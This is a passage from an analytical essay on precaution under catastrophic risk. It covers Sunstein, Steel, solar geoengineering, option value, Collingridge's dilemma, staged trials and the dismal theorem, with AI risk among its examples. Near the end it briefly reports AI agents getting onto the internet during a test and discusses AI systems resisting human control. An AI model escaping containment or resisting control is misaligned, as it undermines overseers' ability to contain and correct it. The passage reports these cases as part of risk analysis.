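Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, such as better defences against hacking. This approach works well for cheap measures, many of which a government could adopt without settling whether the risk is 0.4 per cent or 50. But it doesn't help much in deciding whether to pause development, which only some of the estimates support. A government that rejects a pause because the estimates are unreliable has still chosen to let development continue, and that choice also rests on an uncertain judgement about the risk.

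The disagreement can also matter less than it appears to. In the earlier choice between restricting and allowing a technology, restriction was the better option above a risk of about 9 per cent if extinction was valued at −1,000, and above about 0.01 per cent if it was valued at −1,000,000. The two lowest estimates in the table and the 2023 median are below 9 per cent, while Hubinger's and Irving's are above it. But every estimate in the table is above 0.01 per cent, so if extinction is valued at −1,000,000, restriction is the better option whichever estimate is right, as long as it does not create a comparable danger of its own.

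## What if restricting a technology is also dangerous?

A restriction can create a new danger or leave an old one in place, and either is called a countervailing risk. For example, if a country closes its nuclear power stations for fear of a meltdown, it will probably burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. Some critics think such risks are so common that a strong precautionary principle cannot guide anyone.

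### Sunstein's paralysis objection

The best-known of these critics is the American law professor Cass Sunstein. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepts weak rules such as Rio's. He objects to a strong principle that calls for strict regulation of any risk to health, safety or the environment that passes a minimal test of scientific plausibility, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. He argues that because every option carries some such risk, the principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction".

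Lengthy drug tests, for example, protect patients from unsafe medicines, but some patients die while waiting for medicines that would have saved them. Restrictions can also lead people to switch to something with its own dangers, such as coal or the materials that replaced asbestos. An expensive rule may also cause deaths by making people poorer, since poorer people tend to be less healthy.

The US dispute over arsenic in drinking water shows how these effects add up. Lowering the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10 would have cost more than $200 million a year and saved between six and just over 100 lives. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death ranged from $7 million to $50 million. At those rates, the new limit would have caused between 4 and 29 deaths a year through its cost alone. Officials also worried that higher water bills would drive people to highly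 contaminated private wells. A regulator who had to avoid every possible risk to life could neither keep the old limit nor adopt the new one.

People still feel that the principle tells them what to do. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that this is because they overlook some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, so they notice the side effects of a new drug more than the deaths it would have prevented. Many assume that nature is benign. They fear air crashes more than heat waves because crashes come to mind more easily, and they often react to how terrible an outcome would be without considering how likely it is. When a sniper was shooting people around Washington in October 2002, some residents drove further to avoid him and probably put themselves in more danger on the roads.

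This explains many bad precautions, but similar biases can lead people to take too few. Sunstein concedes that officials may ignore risks beyond the short term and that people are often unrealistically optimistic. The risk of human extinction should be especially easy to overlook, because nobody has a memory of such an event.

The paralysis objection succeeds against the strong principle if officials must apply it to every possible risk of every option, but few of the principle's supporters want that. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) defends it as a way of shifting the burden of proof, so that companies have to research the dangers of their products. Such a rule does not forbid everything, although patients may still die while the tests go on. An official can also reach a decision in the arsenic case. She should adopt the new limit if it would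 save 100 lives and cause 29 deaths, but not if it would save only 6. To decide, however, she has to compare the dangers, and the strong principle includes no method for doing so.

### When the precaution might be the catastrophe

*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains a related problem about catastrophes that the philosopher Neil Manson raised in 2002. Manson considered a "catastrophe principle" that requires a remedy whenever an activity might, for all anyone knows, have catastrophic effects. This principle has the same structure as Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal suffering. The usual reply to Pascal is that there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest.

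Manson objects that a precaution might also lead to catastrophe. Cutting carbon emissions, for example, might cause an economic depression that leads to nuclear war. This is far-fetched, but the catastrophe principle applies to any possible catastrophe, so it forbids cutting emissions as well as failing to cut them.

The dangers Sunstein cites are mostly well documented, while those in Manson's objection need only be conceivable. A regulator can therefore answer Manson's objection by requiring a credible mechanism for any claimed danger. This requirement does not help when both the technology and its restriction could credibly lead to catastrophe.

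In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) has since defended worst-case reasoning, in limited conditions, for choices in which people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. He builds on Gardiner's conditions for maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option has a far worse worst case than the other, the possible gains are not hugely different, and people would not lose too much by avoiding the worst case.

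Suppose a new technology might bring a country $2 billion a year or lose it $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it, but Sunstein would probably allow it, because the country can easily bear the loss. He also worries about a society that spends heavily to remove each of a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability. It might have no money left to address a very bad hazard that has a 90 per cent chance of happening. He wants regulators to consider "miracles" too, meaning enormous benefits of low or unknown probability. His earlier article *Maximin* calls these a possible mirror image of worst-case scenarios, and says maximin is generally a bad rule for regulation because it is likely to leave people worse off.

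Yet Sunstein ends the 2024 article by endorsing strong protective measures against genuine catastrophes of unknown probability, including those from AI, when it would be imprudent to wait and learn. He adds, "if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it". This is surprising because he made the paralysis objection himself, and by his own account unnecessary precautions can kill people. His conclusion is reasonable if the precautions are much less dangerous than the catastrophe, but in the hard cases people disagree about whether they are.

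### Steel's proportionality

Daniel Steel answers the paralysis objection by requiring a precautionary rule to be proportional, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a rule must not recommend a precaution that it would also forbid. Efficiency means that, among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer the less costly ones.

A rule against anything that might do any harm is inconsistent. It would forbid both burning coal, which pollutes, and a carbon tax, which might cause some people to lose their jobs. Steel prefers a rule that restricts or phases out any activity that could lead to a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. Climate change could severely harm many millions of people, so the rule applies to greenhouse gas emissions. Steel cites estimates that an effective carbon tax would reduce world output by 1 to 3.5 per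 cent by 2050. That is a large cost, but he sees little reason to think it would be catastrophic, so the rule permits the tax.

Closing every coal, oil and gas plant tomorrow would fail the same test, because hospitals and food supplies would collapse. Consistency therefore rules out some drastic remedies as well as dangerous activities. If a carbon tax and rationing would each reduce emissions enough, efficiency favours whichever costs less.

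This is a good answer to Sunstein's claim that a strong principle must forbid everything. It also usefully requires an official who accepts thin evidence against a technology to accept equally thin evidence against her own ban. But it is hard to decide what counts as "enough". Suppose one measure costs £1 billion and reduces the chance of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, while another costs £1.1 billion and reduces it to 0.1 per cent. The first is the efficient choice if a 1 per cent risk is acceptable and the second if it isn't, but efficiency does not determine whether that risk is acceptable.

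Boyer-Kassem (2019), in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, finds Steel's approach convincing overall but points out that it is not a ready-made rule. Steel leaves the harm and knowledge conditions adjustable, so officials can change both to support a policy they already wanted, as long as they remain consistent.

### Cooling the planet with particles

Solar geoengineering is a harder test for Steel's rule, because either using it or refusing to use it could end in disaster. The most discussed method is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most of the weather, where they would reflect some sunlight into space. This would probably be cheap and would cool the planet quickly. It would also change rainfall in ways that are hard to predict, and it would not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic.

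In a case study published with Beckstead and Ord's *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014), Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh point out that a single country, or even a rich individual, could in principle deploy the technology. They add that once it is available, doing nothing is also a decision with long-term consequences.

Particles put into the stratosphere to cool the planet fall out within a few years, so people would have to keep replacing them. If they stopped, temperatures would rise quickly towards the level they would have reached without the particles, which is called termination shock. Farmers might not know what to plant, because the crops that suited each region would keep changing.

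In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) thinks a sudden stop is unlikely in normal times, since everyone would have a strong reason to continue. The danger is that a war or pandemic stops the flights, and the survivors then face rapid warming as well. He calls this a double catastrophe and thinks it could cause human extinction.

The risk of a double catastrophe depends heavily on how long people need the particles. Baum cites an analysis that puts the chance of nuclear war at between 0.1 and 1 per cent a year. If the chance stayed constant and each year was independent, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be:

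| Years of spraying | At 0.1% a year | At 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 39% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63% | More than 99.9% |

Some nuclear wars would not end the spraying, but other disasters could, including the volcanic eruptions and solar flares that Cremer and Kemp (2024) mention in *Democratising Risk*. They note that the danger also depends on how much warming the particles are offsetting. Fifty years of mild cooling while countries cut their emissions would therefore be much safer than centuries of heavy cooling while emissions keep rising.

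Refusing to use the particles could also be catastrophic. People can't cool themselves by sweating once the wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity, rises above 35°C. Baum reports that under some scenarios much of the world's land would sometimes exceed this limit, and anyone there without air conditioning would die.

Steel's rule then gives the following results:

| Policy | Plausible route to catastrophe | Passes the consistency test? |
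|---|---|---|
| Use the particles for centuries | Another disaster stops the spraying | No |
| Ban them permanently while emissions stay high | Extreme heat across large regions | No |
| Cut emissions quickly | None as serious, if governments manage it well | Yes |

Under the rule, governments should cut emissions rapidly as long as doing so can still prevent the worst warming, even though the cuts cost far more than the particles. If the cuts come too late, the rule can no longer be used to choose a policy. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so a future government could find that both using the particles and banning them might lead to catastrophe, and that no third policy would work in time.

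If the ban passes the test because emissions, not the ban, would cause the catastrophe, then a government that withheld a vaccine during a plague would also pass, because the virus would cause the deaths. Defenders of the rule could instead demand stronger evidence until only one of the catastrophes still counts. This may be sensible, but it amounts to asking which catastrophe is more likely, and the rule was meant to work without that comparison.

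Baum thinks civilisation might well survive ordinary warming but collapse after a sudden stop. If so, he suggests, it may be best not to use the particles, however painful the warming gets and however unlikely a sudden stop is. But the likelihood of a sudden stop matters. If the chance of collapse were one in a million with the particles and one in a thousand without them, refusing to use them would put civilisation at greater risk. His recommendation to do research now and decide later is better supported, since he wrote in 2014 that warming was not yet bad enough to justify the risk.

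Public bodies disagree about researching solar geoengineering as well as using it. In December 2024 the European Commission's scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium on using it to offset warming, but said responsible research could continue. In May 2025 a British government agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, announced about £57 million for research into cooling the climate, including some small outdoor experiments. The following month Florida made it a crime to release substances into its air to change the weather, the temperature or the amount of sunlight. Since 2023, African environment ministers have been calling for an international agreement against using the technology.

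A moratorium on use passes Steel's test much more easily than a ban on research. A government can lift a moratorium if the warming becomes unbearable, but if it has banned research, it will have to choose between extreme heat and a technology nobody understands. Opponents of research reply that the prospect of a cheap remedy will weaken efforts to cut emissions. This countervailing risk is real, and governments could reduce it by tying research money to emissions targets.

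### Does survival need new technology?

Baum sees solar geoengineering as one case of what he calls the great downside dilemma. The dilemma arises when a technology would greatly improve people's lives if it worked but could destroy civilisation if it failed. He compares it to deciding whether to play Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most healthy, comfortable people would refuse, but someone poor and dying of a disease the money could cure might reasonably accept.

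His other main example is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that, like people, is capable across many domains. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, but without it humanity has a 60 per cent chance of dying out from something else. The chance of survival is 50 per cent with the AI and 40 per cent without it, so anyone who cares only about survival should launch it.

The example leaves out when the dangers would arrive. If the AI might kill everyone next year and the other dangers are spread over three centuries, people have time to reduce the other dangers in some other way. Baum suggests improving the human condition, for instance by cutting emissions and helping the world's poor, so that a desperate gamble looks less attractive. This advice is useful even if nobody can estimate the probabilities, but it will not stop a company that takes the gamble for profit.

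Some supporters of biotechnology go further and argue that precaution requires innovation. People live crowded together in cities, where a deadly new disease could spread faster than they could adapt to it. On this view, a cautious society should develop powerful medical technologies, perhaps including changes to genes that children inherit, because it might not survive without them. Toby Ord has argued more generally that if technological progress stopped completely, natural hazards would eventually destroy humanity.

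"Eventual" could mean a very long time. Beckstead and Ord put a figure on Bostrom's point about humanity's long survival. If nature had a one in 500 chance of wiping humans out in each century, the chance of lasting the 2,000 centuries they have existed would be

(1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

or less than 2 per cent, so the true risk is probably lower. Human survival is weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason as the Earth's survival was in the collider debate, but the long survival of other mammal species points the same way. Sunstein is right that nature is not benign, and smallpox alone killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. But for extinction in particular, it is reasonable to fear a powerful new technology more than nature.

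Cremer and Kemp say they have seen no convincing analysis showing that existing technology and better use of resources could not protect humanity. They also see no reason why defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes would require every other dangerous invention. This is a good reply to the claim that all progress must continue, but it does not fully answer the argument about disease, because the same knowledge of viruses may help one laboratory make a vaccine and another make a weapon.

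Cremer and Kemp also doubt that anyone can reliably tell, years or decades ahead, which technologies will be dangerous. They use this doubt to criticise Bostrom's proposal to speed up protective technologies and slow down risky ones, but it also applies to their own suggestion of developing asteroid defences while avoiding other inventions. The need for innovation is therefore a good reason to exempt a particular defence from a restriction when its supporters can say which danger it would reduce and how.

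### When the response does the damage

Governments have often used threats to justify emergency powers that were themselves harmful. Cremer and Kemp call this the "Stomp Reflex" and treat it as an example of response risk, the danger that comes from the response to a hazard. The Patriot Act, which the US Congress passed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, provided much of the basis for the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Emergency powers also helped destroy the Roman Republic and Germany's Weimar Republic.

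Cremer and Kemp's closest example to extinction risk is the American response to nuclear weapons. The government gave the president sole authority to launch a nuclear attack and built an enormous system of military secrecy. They argue that this made the country less democratic without necessarily making it safer. They fear that the threat of human extinction could justify even more extreme measures, since almost any sacrifice seems small compared with extinction.

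Cremer and Kemp point in particular to Bostrom's 2019 discussion of technologies that might let a few people devastate civilisation. Bostrom described a possible defence in which everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, while officials and AI systems watched for dangerous behaviour. They reply that there is little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They add that the armed forces, large technology companies and powerful states that would run such a system are also the main creators of the dangers.

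These cases are a serious warning, but they do not show how often drastic responses do more harm than good, because Cremer and Kemp chose them to illustrate the problem. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This evidence is more systematic, but badly run countries may both give their leaders more powers and handle disasters worse.

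The danger of a restriction also depends on how it is enforced. A ban on releasing particles into the stratosphere would need inspectors and perhaps satellites, whereas a ban on anything a person could build in a garage might need something close to the camera surveillance Bostrom describes. After the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, governments agreed on a treaty in 1976 against the hostile use of weather modification. Cremer and Kemp think the treaty curtailed further research, and it involved no surveillance of ordinary citizens.

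Steel's consistency test applies to emergency measures as well as to technologies. Bostrom would allow a state, as a last resort, to attack a nuclear-armed country for refusing to regulate a dangerous technology. Steel's rule would forbid such an attack because it could very plausibly lead to catastrophe. Permanent worldwide surveillance might also fail the test, if a dictator could use it to hold power indefinitely.

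Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate on such policies before governments adopt them. This would give a say to the people who would bear the risks of both the technology and the restriction, and they might notice dangers that specialists had missed. But citizens of one country may vote for a policy whose worst effects fall on another. For example, one country could vote to use solar geoengineering to cool its summers, which could leave its neighbours with less rain.

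## When is it worth waiting to learn more?

A government that sees danger both in a technology and in restricting it can delay the decision and try to learn more. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what people lose by waiting and what they learn in the meantime.

Suppose a technology would bring benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous, in which case adopting it in either period causes a permanent loss of 150. If the government adopts it now, the expected value is

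10 + 10 − (0.1 × 150) = 5

If researchers can find out during the first period whether the technology is dangerous, the government can wait and adopt it only if it is safe. It gives up the first period's benefit of 10 but has a 90 per cent chance of getting the second period's, so waiting is worth 9. If nobody learns anything in the first period, the government faces the same 10 per cent risk in the second, with only one period of benefits left. Adopting then would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so a government that waited would never adopt. Waiting is therefore worth 0, and the government should adopt now.

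Option value is the extra value of a choice that keeps alternatives open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced a version called quasi-option value for decisions about developing wild land, which is hard to reverse. In the example it is 9, the difference between waiting with the prospect of an answer and waiting without one. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, warned against confusing this with the net advantage of waiting over adopting now, which is 9 − 5 = 4. Unlike quasi-option value, the net advantage can be negative. If the chance of danger were 5 per cent, adopting now would be worth 12.5 and waiting 9.5, so the government should go ahead even though any loss would be permanent and an answer was coming.

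The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists three conditions for quasi-option value in its guide to cost-benefit analysis: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If the loss came only if the technology was still in use in the second period, and the government could stop in time, it could adopt now, take the first 10 and continue only if the news was good.

| Situation | Adopt now | Wait, then decide |
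|---|---|---|
| Loss is permanent, waiting reveals the danger | 5 | 9 |
| Loss is permanent, waiting reveals nothing | 5 | 0 |
| Government learns either way and can stop in time | 19 | 9 |

Research rarely gives a perfect answer. If researchers detect a real danger only half the time, and the government adopts the technology whenever they find nothing, waiting is worth 2, less than adopting now. Waiting is the better choice only if they detect more than about 71 per cent of real dangers.

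If the loss is 15,000 instead of 150, adopting now is clearly a mistake, and so is adopting later unless the research would catch at least 99.4 per cent of real dangers. For a technology that might cause extinction, it is therefore fairly easy to show that waiting is better than adopting today, but much harder to say what evidence would justify ending the wait. Inconclusive research could prolong it indefinitely.

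Option value can also count against a precaution. Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, describes a project, such as a dam, that costs 500, earns 200 at once and later earns either 1,000 or nothing, with equal chances. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, building now is worth about 155, but waiting to see whether the project will be profitable is worth about 227. The same reasoning applies if the project is an expensive filter for a pollutant that may turn out to be harmless, since the owner cannot get the money back. Option value can therefore be used to argue for delaying a technology or for delaying its regulation, so people on both sides have to work out which mistake would be harder to undo.

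### Does the prospect of better science call for earlier precaution?

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration says only that uncertainty is no excuse for delay. A bolder claim is that people should take more precautions now because they expect to know more later. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000), Gollier, Jullien and Treich tested this claim with a model of a product that may turn out to be toxic. People use the product in two periods, and the damage depends on how much they use in total. The economists compared how much two societies would use now if both held the same beliefs today but only one expected better research before the second period.

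Expecting to learn whether a product is toxic has two opposing effects on how much of it people use now. They can use it normally and stop if it proves toxic, so they worry less about the future and use more today. But if the answer is bad news, they will already have had some exposure, which gives them a reason to cut back now.

Which effect is stronger depends on two features of people's preferences. Absolute risk aversion, A, measures how much someone would pay to avoid a small gamble. Absolute prudence, P, measures how much she sets aside to prepare for a risk she cannot avoid. If v(c) is the value she gets from consuming an amount c, and each prime mark stands for taking a derivative, then

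A = −v″(c) ÷ v′(c)

P = −v‴(c) ÷ v″(c)

Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of better science justifies earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion (P > 2A).

Economists commonly assume constant relative risk aversion, meaning that a person's attitude to gambling a given share of her wealth does not change as she gets richer. A coefficient γ describes that attitude, and v′(c) = c^(−γ). Taking further derivatives gives A = γ ÷ c and P = (γ + 1) ÷ c. The condition then becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1.

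The coefficient also measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as a person consumes more. To someone who consumes twice as much as another person, an extra pound is worth half as much when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2 and about 71 per cent as much when γ is 0.5. Most economic models use a value of 1 or more. Published estimates run from 0.1 to 100, and explaining the high historical returns on shares would require a value of around 30. Many climate models use a value of exactly 1, at which the two effects cancel out. Gollier and colleagues suggest that this may be why the modellers found that future learning hardly affected the best policy today.

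The irreversibility effect gives people who expect to learn more a separate reason to hold back, because they may later want to undo their exposure and be unable to. Gollier and colleagues modeled this by adding a rule that people cannot remove the toxic substance faster than it decays naturally. In the paper's simulation, the expected research ranged from useless to good enough to shift the odds of serious harm from 50:50 to either 70:30 or 30:70.

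| γ | Effect of better research on use today, if exposure is reversible | If exposure is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls from 10 to 4 | Falls from 10 to less than 2 |
| 1 | No change | Falls once the research is informative enough |
| 2 | Rises | Falls slightly over one range, rises over another |

When γ is 2, the two effects work against each other, and the answer depends on how good the research is. Gollier and colleagues also cite a 1997 climate model in which irreversibility could justify higher emissions today.

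The result is only about whether expected learning adds to the case for precaution. A society whose people have a γ of 2 may still have good reason to cut back on a toxic product because of what it already knows. The model also fits pollution better than extinction, because people can use a little less of a chemical and suffer a little less damage. For a technology that either kills everyone or doesn't, the earlier all-or-nothing example is a closer match. In that example, irreversibility and the chance to learn made waiting better without any assumption about prudence.

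### Learning in the laboratory or through use

In the first example, the government learned the answer while it waited. Fisher and Hanemann called this independent learning. A biologist, for instance, can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. They distinguished it from dependent learning, in which people find out only by going ahead, as when an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to know whether there is oil off the Californian coast. They accepted that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, but thought independent learning was often more relevant, since most of the uncertainty was usually about the environment.

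Economists have revived this dispute for AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it becomes that none will happen. In the model, the best policy is to adopt the new technology slowly at first and then speed up, starting with the sectors where misuse would do the least damage.

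In one illustration, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20 per cent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes's rule, 20 years without a disaster would lower that chance to about 8 per cent, and 40 years would lower it to about 3 per cent. If the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows at 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60.

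In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly if the damage it could do is large and grows with its productivity, as it might if a more capable AI system were also better at cyberattacks. Faster growth then makes a disaster worse. It also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. The model's planner is risk-neutral, so her caution comes from irreversibility rather than risk aversion.

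Gans (2024) reached a different conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* by changing one assumption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology, while Gans assumes that society discovers harm only by using the technology, and sooner when use is wider.

Suppose an AI system brings benefits of 10 a year for two years, but there is a 30 per cent chance that it also does damage of 50 a year. The government can withdraw it after the first year. The first year of use has an expected value of 10 − 15 = −5. If that year reveals whether the system is harmful, the government will keep it only if it is harmless, so the second year is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and adopting is worth 2 overall. The government should therefore adopt if use is the only way to learn, even though it expects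 to lose in the first year. But if a laboratory could find the answer in the same time, waiting would be worth 7, so the government should wait.

When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn through use leads optimists to adopt less at first and pessimists to adopt more. With the same figures and no chance to learn, a planner who put the risk at 15 per cent would adopt everywhere, and one who put it at 21 per cent would adopt nowhere. In Gans's model, which allows learning, the optimist should start with about 71 per cent of possible uses and the pessimist with about 47 per cent. The table compares his general results for the first period with a world in which nobody can learn.

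| How harm comes to light | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for optimists; faster for some pessimists |
| In a laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists; no change for pessimists |

Which assumption is right depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when conditions in the laboratory resemble those outside, as they often do for drugs and building materials. They work less well when the harm depends on how millions of people change their behaviour. For example, a laboratory test can't show what chatbots will do to schools over ten years. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early adoption may help people learn, or may increase the risk.

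Gans was thinking mainly of harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, which people would survive and could study. Applying his argument to extinction requires the extra assumption that early use would reveal smaller problems that warn of the larger one, which may well happen.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator caps how much a company may scale up a technology in each period and raises or holds the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company is learning privately or how far the company's interests differ from society's. If the company goes slower than the cap, it is probably keeping its options open in case of bad news, which also benefits everyone else. The proof assumes that the regulator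 can enforce the cap and knows how much society would gain or lose at each scale, which is hard to know for a new technology.

Researchers can also use a delay to make a technology safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, more capable systems and safety research. He based his figures on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that put the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent if development runs at full speed. In the model, the risk falls to 8 per cent if the company does safety research first, then resumes development while still putting spare computing power into safety. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of services.

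That result depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. Gan calculates that if the research is less than 57 per cent as productive as he assumes, no policy could keep the monthly risk below his ceiling without delaying development by more than a year. A pause also does nothing about the danger from systems already in use. And a later pause may be worth more than an early one, as it can be in a model of Bostrom's, because research may be more productive by then. But waiting leaves people unprotected in the meantime.

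### Too early to know, too late to control

In these models, waiting means keeping the technology off the market while the government learns more. If the government lets companies sell it in the meantime, people will start using it, and by the time the evidence arrives, the government may have lost much of its power to act on it.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in 1980. Early on, he wrote, people can control a technology but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once those effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In 1908, for example, engineers could easily have changed the car's design, but nobody could have predicted the smog. By the time a scientist traced the smog over Los Angeles to car exhaust in the 1950s, millions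 of people already depended on cars.

Collingridge mainly advised choosing technologies whose faults people can find quickly and correct cheaply. For example, many small power stations are easier to replace than a few enormous ones, though they may cost more to run. He also wanted governments to keep alternatives available and to keep monitoring technologies after approving them, much as planners who use robust methods set triggers for changing course. According to Genus and Stirling, he thought people should avoid decisions that they cannot take in small steps.

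The dilemma is real, but several conditions soften it, as Edward Parson found in *Social Control of Technological Risks* when he compared it with about forty years of experience. A new engine, for example, may burn fuel in an unfamiliar way, but chemists already know what its exhaust does to lungs. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers build in several layers of protection because they cannot predict every failure. Collingridge had treated nuclear power as the clearest case of his dilemma. Yet even the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 was projected to cause about 4,000 deaths from cancer, fewer than American coal-fired power stations caused in a typical year.

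Control was slowest when scientists discovered a new way for something to cause harm. They warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer, but governments did not agree to limit them until 1987. Parson points out that regulators can safely act late only if the delay does not lead to sudden collapse or irreversible damage. Extinction is irreversible, so regulators cannot safely act late on technologies that could cause it.

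Parson also considers research that some experts feared could threaten humanity's survival. Scientists went ahead with early gene-splicing experiments and particle colliders after studying the dangers, and nothing terrible happened. He says the assessments may have been sound, or people may have been lucky. The outcomes alone can't show which, because even if the two kinds of research had each carried an independent 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, there would have been an 81 per cent chance of surviving both.

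### When a small trial risks everything

Staged trials are the usual way out of Collingridge's dilemma because they let people learn from use while the technology is still easy to withdraw. Suppose a new drug kills one patient in 1,000. A trial with 3,000 patients would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one death, and three deaths on average. If doctors gave the drug to 10 million people without a trial, about 10,000 would die. The trial is worthwhile because the harm is roughly proportional to the number of people who take the drug.

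The harm from a self-spreading virus is not proportional to the size of the first release. The earlier example of a technology with a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of 150 shows why this matters. If the government first tries it at 1 per cent of full scale, the trial brings a benefit of 0.1 and reveals whether the technology is dangerous.

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Adopt fully now | 5 |
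| Never adopt | 0 |
| Wait for a reliable laboratory answer | 9 |
| Small trial, where 1 per cent of the use causes 1 per cent of the loss | 8.95 |
| Small trial, where any use causes the whole loss | −5.9 |

The trial is nearly as good as finding out in a laboratory, for free, whether the technology is dangerous, provided that harm is proportional to use. But if any use of a dangerous technology causes the whole loss, the trial is the worst policy in the table, because it carries the same risk as full adoption and brings almost none of the first period's benefits.

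Many real cases would fall in between. If the technology is dangerous, a small trial might have some chance of causing the whole loss and otherwise do only minor damage. With these figures, the trial is better than immediate adoption if that chance is below about 27 per cent, and better than never adopting if it is below about 60 per cent. If the loss were 15,000, the trial would be worthwhile only if the chance were below about half of 1 per cent.

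*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, repeats a warning from research on investment that a staged decision counts as an option only if its possible losses are limited. A trial of new accounting software meets this condition because the company can lose only the price of the trial, but releasing a contagious virus on one island does not, because the virus could spread elsewhere.

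Scientists can sometimes limit the loss by first studying a harmless strain of a virus, or one altered so that it cannot reproduce outside the laboratory. AI developers can test a system on computers with no outside connection, but they have to make sure that the isolation works. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during their test, so a regulator should not assume that a trial is contained just because its organisers intended it to be.

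A trial can also be safe but reveal too little. An AI system too weak to resist human control provides little evidence about how a much stronger one would behave, even after a hundred successful trials. If the danger appears only above some level of capability, developers need other evidence of safety before they first run a system that might exceed that level.

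## How much should be given up to lower the risk of extinction?

Research, trials and delays all cost money, and some of them lead to deaths, so a government needs an idea of how much safety is worth. Taleb and colleagues put no limit on it, because they treat ruin as infinitely bad. The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar result with the ordinary tools of cost-benefit analysis in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He showed that, under certain conditions, the expected loss from a possible catastrophe has no upper limit, a result economists call the dismal theorem.

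### The dismal theorem

The theorem depends partly on how quickly outcomes become less likely as they get worse. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, extreme outcomes become rare so fast that an analyst can ignore those beyond some point. In a fat-tailed distribution, the probability falls more slowly than exponentially, and the extremes may matter more than everything else.

Weitzman argued that ignorance fattens the tails of a probability distribution, which means that extreme outcomes should be given more probability. If economists knew exactly how widely future growth could vary, they might describe it with a bell curve. But they have to estimate the spread from a limited record that contains few disasters, and allowing for the chance that the true spread is larger than it looks makes the extremes much more likely. His example was climate change. He guessed from 22 studies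 that doubling greenhouse gases had about a 5 per cent chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 10°C and about a 1 per cent chance of warming it by more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and climate scientists have since narrowed the range.

The theorem also depends on how much worse each further loss is. Suppose the harm quadruples every time people's consumption halves, as it does when γ, the coefficient of risk aversion in Gollier's model, is 3. The table compares, with invented figures, two ways the probability might fall.

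| Consumption left | Harm | Probability halves each time | Probability × harm | Probability falls tenfold each time | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 1 in 200 | 0.02 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.004 |
| 1/8 | 16 | 1 in 400 | 0.04 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0016 |
| 1/16 | 64 | 1 in 800 | 0.08 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00064 |

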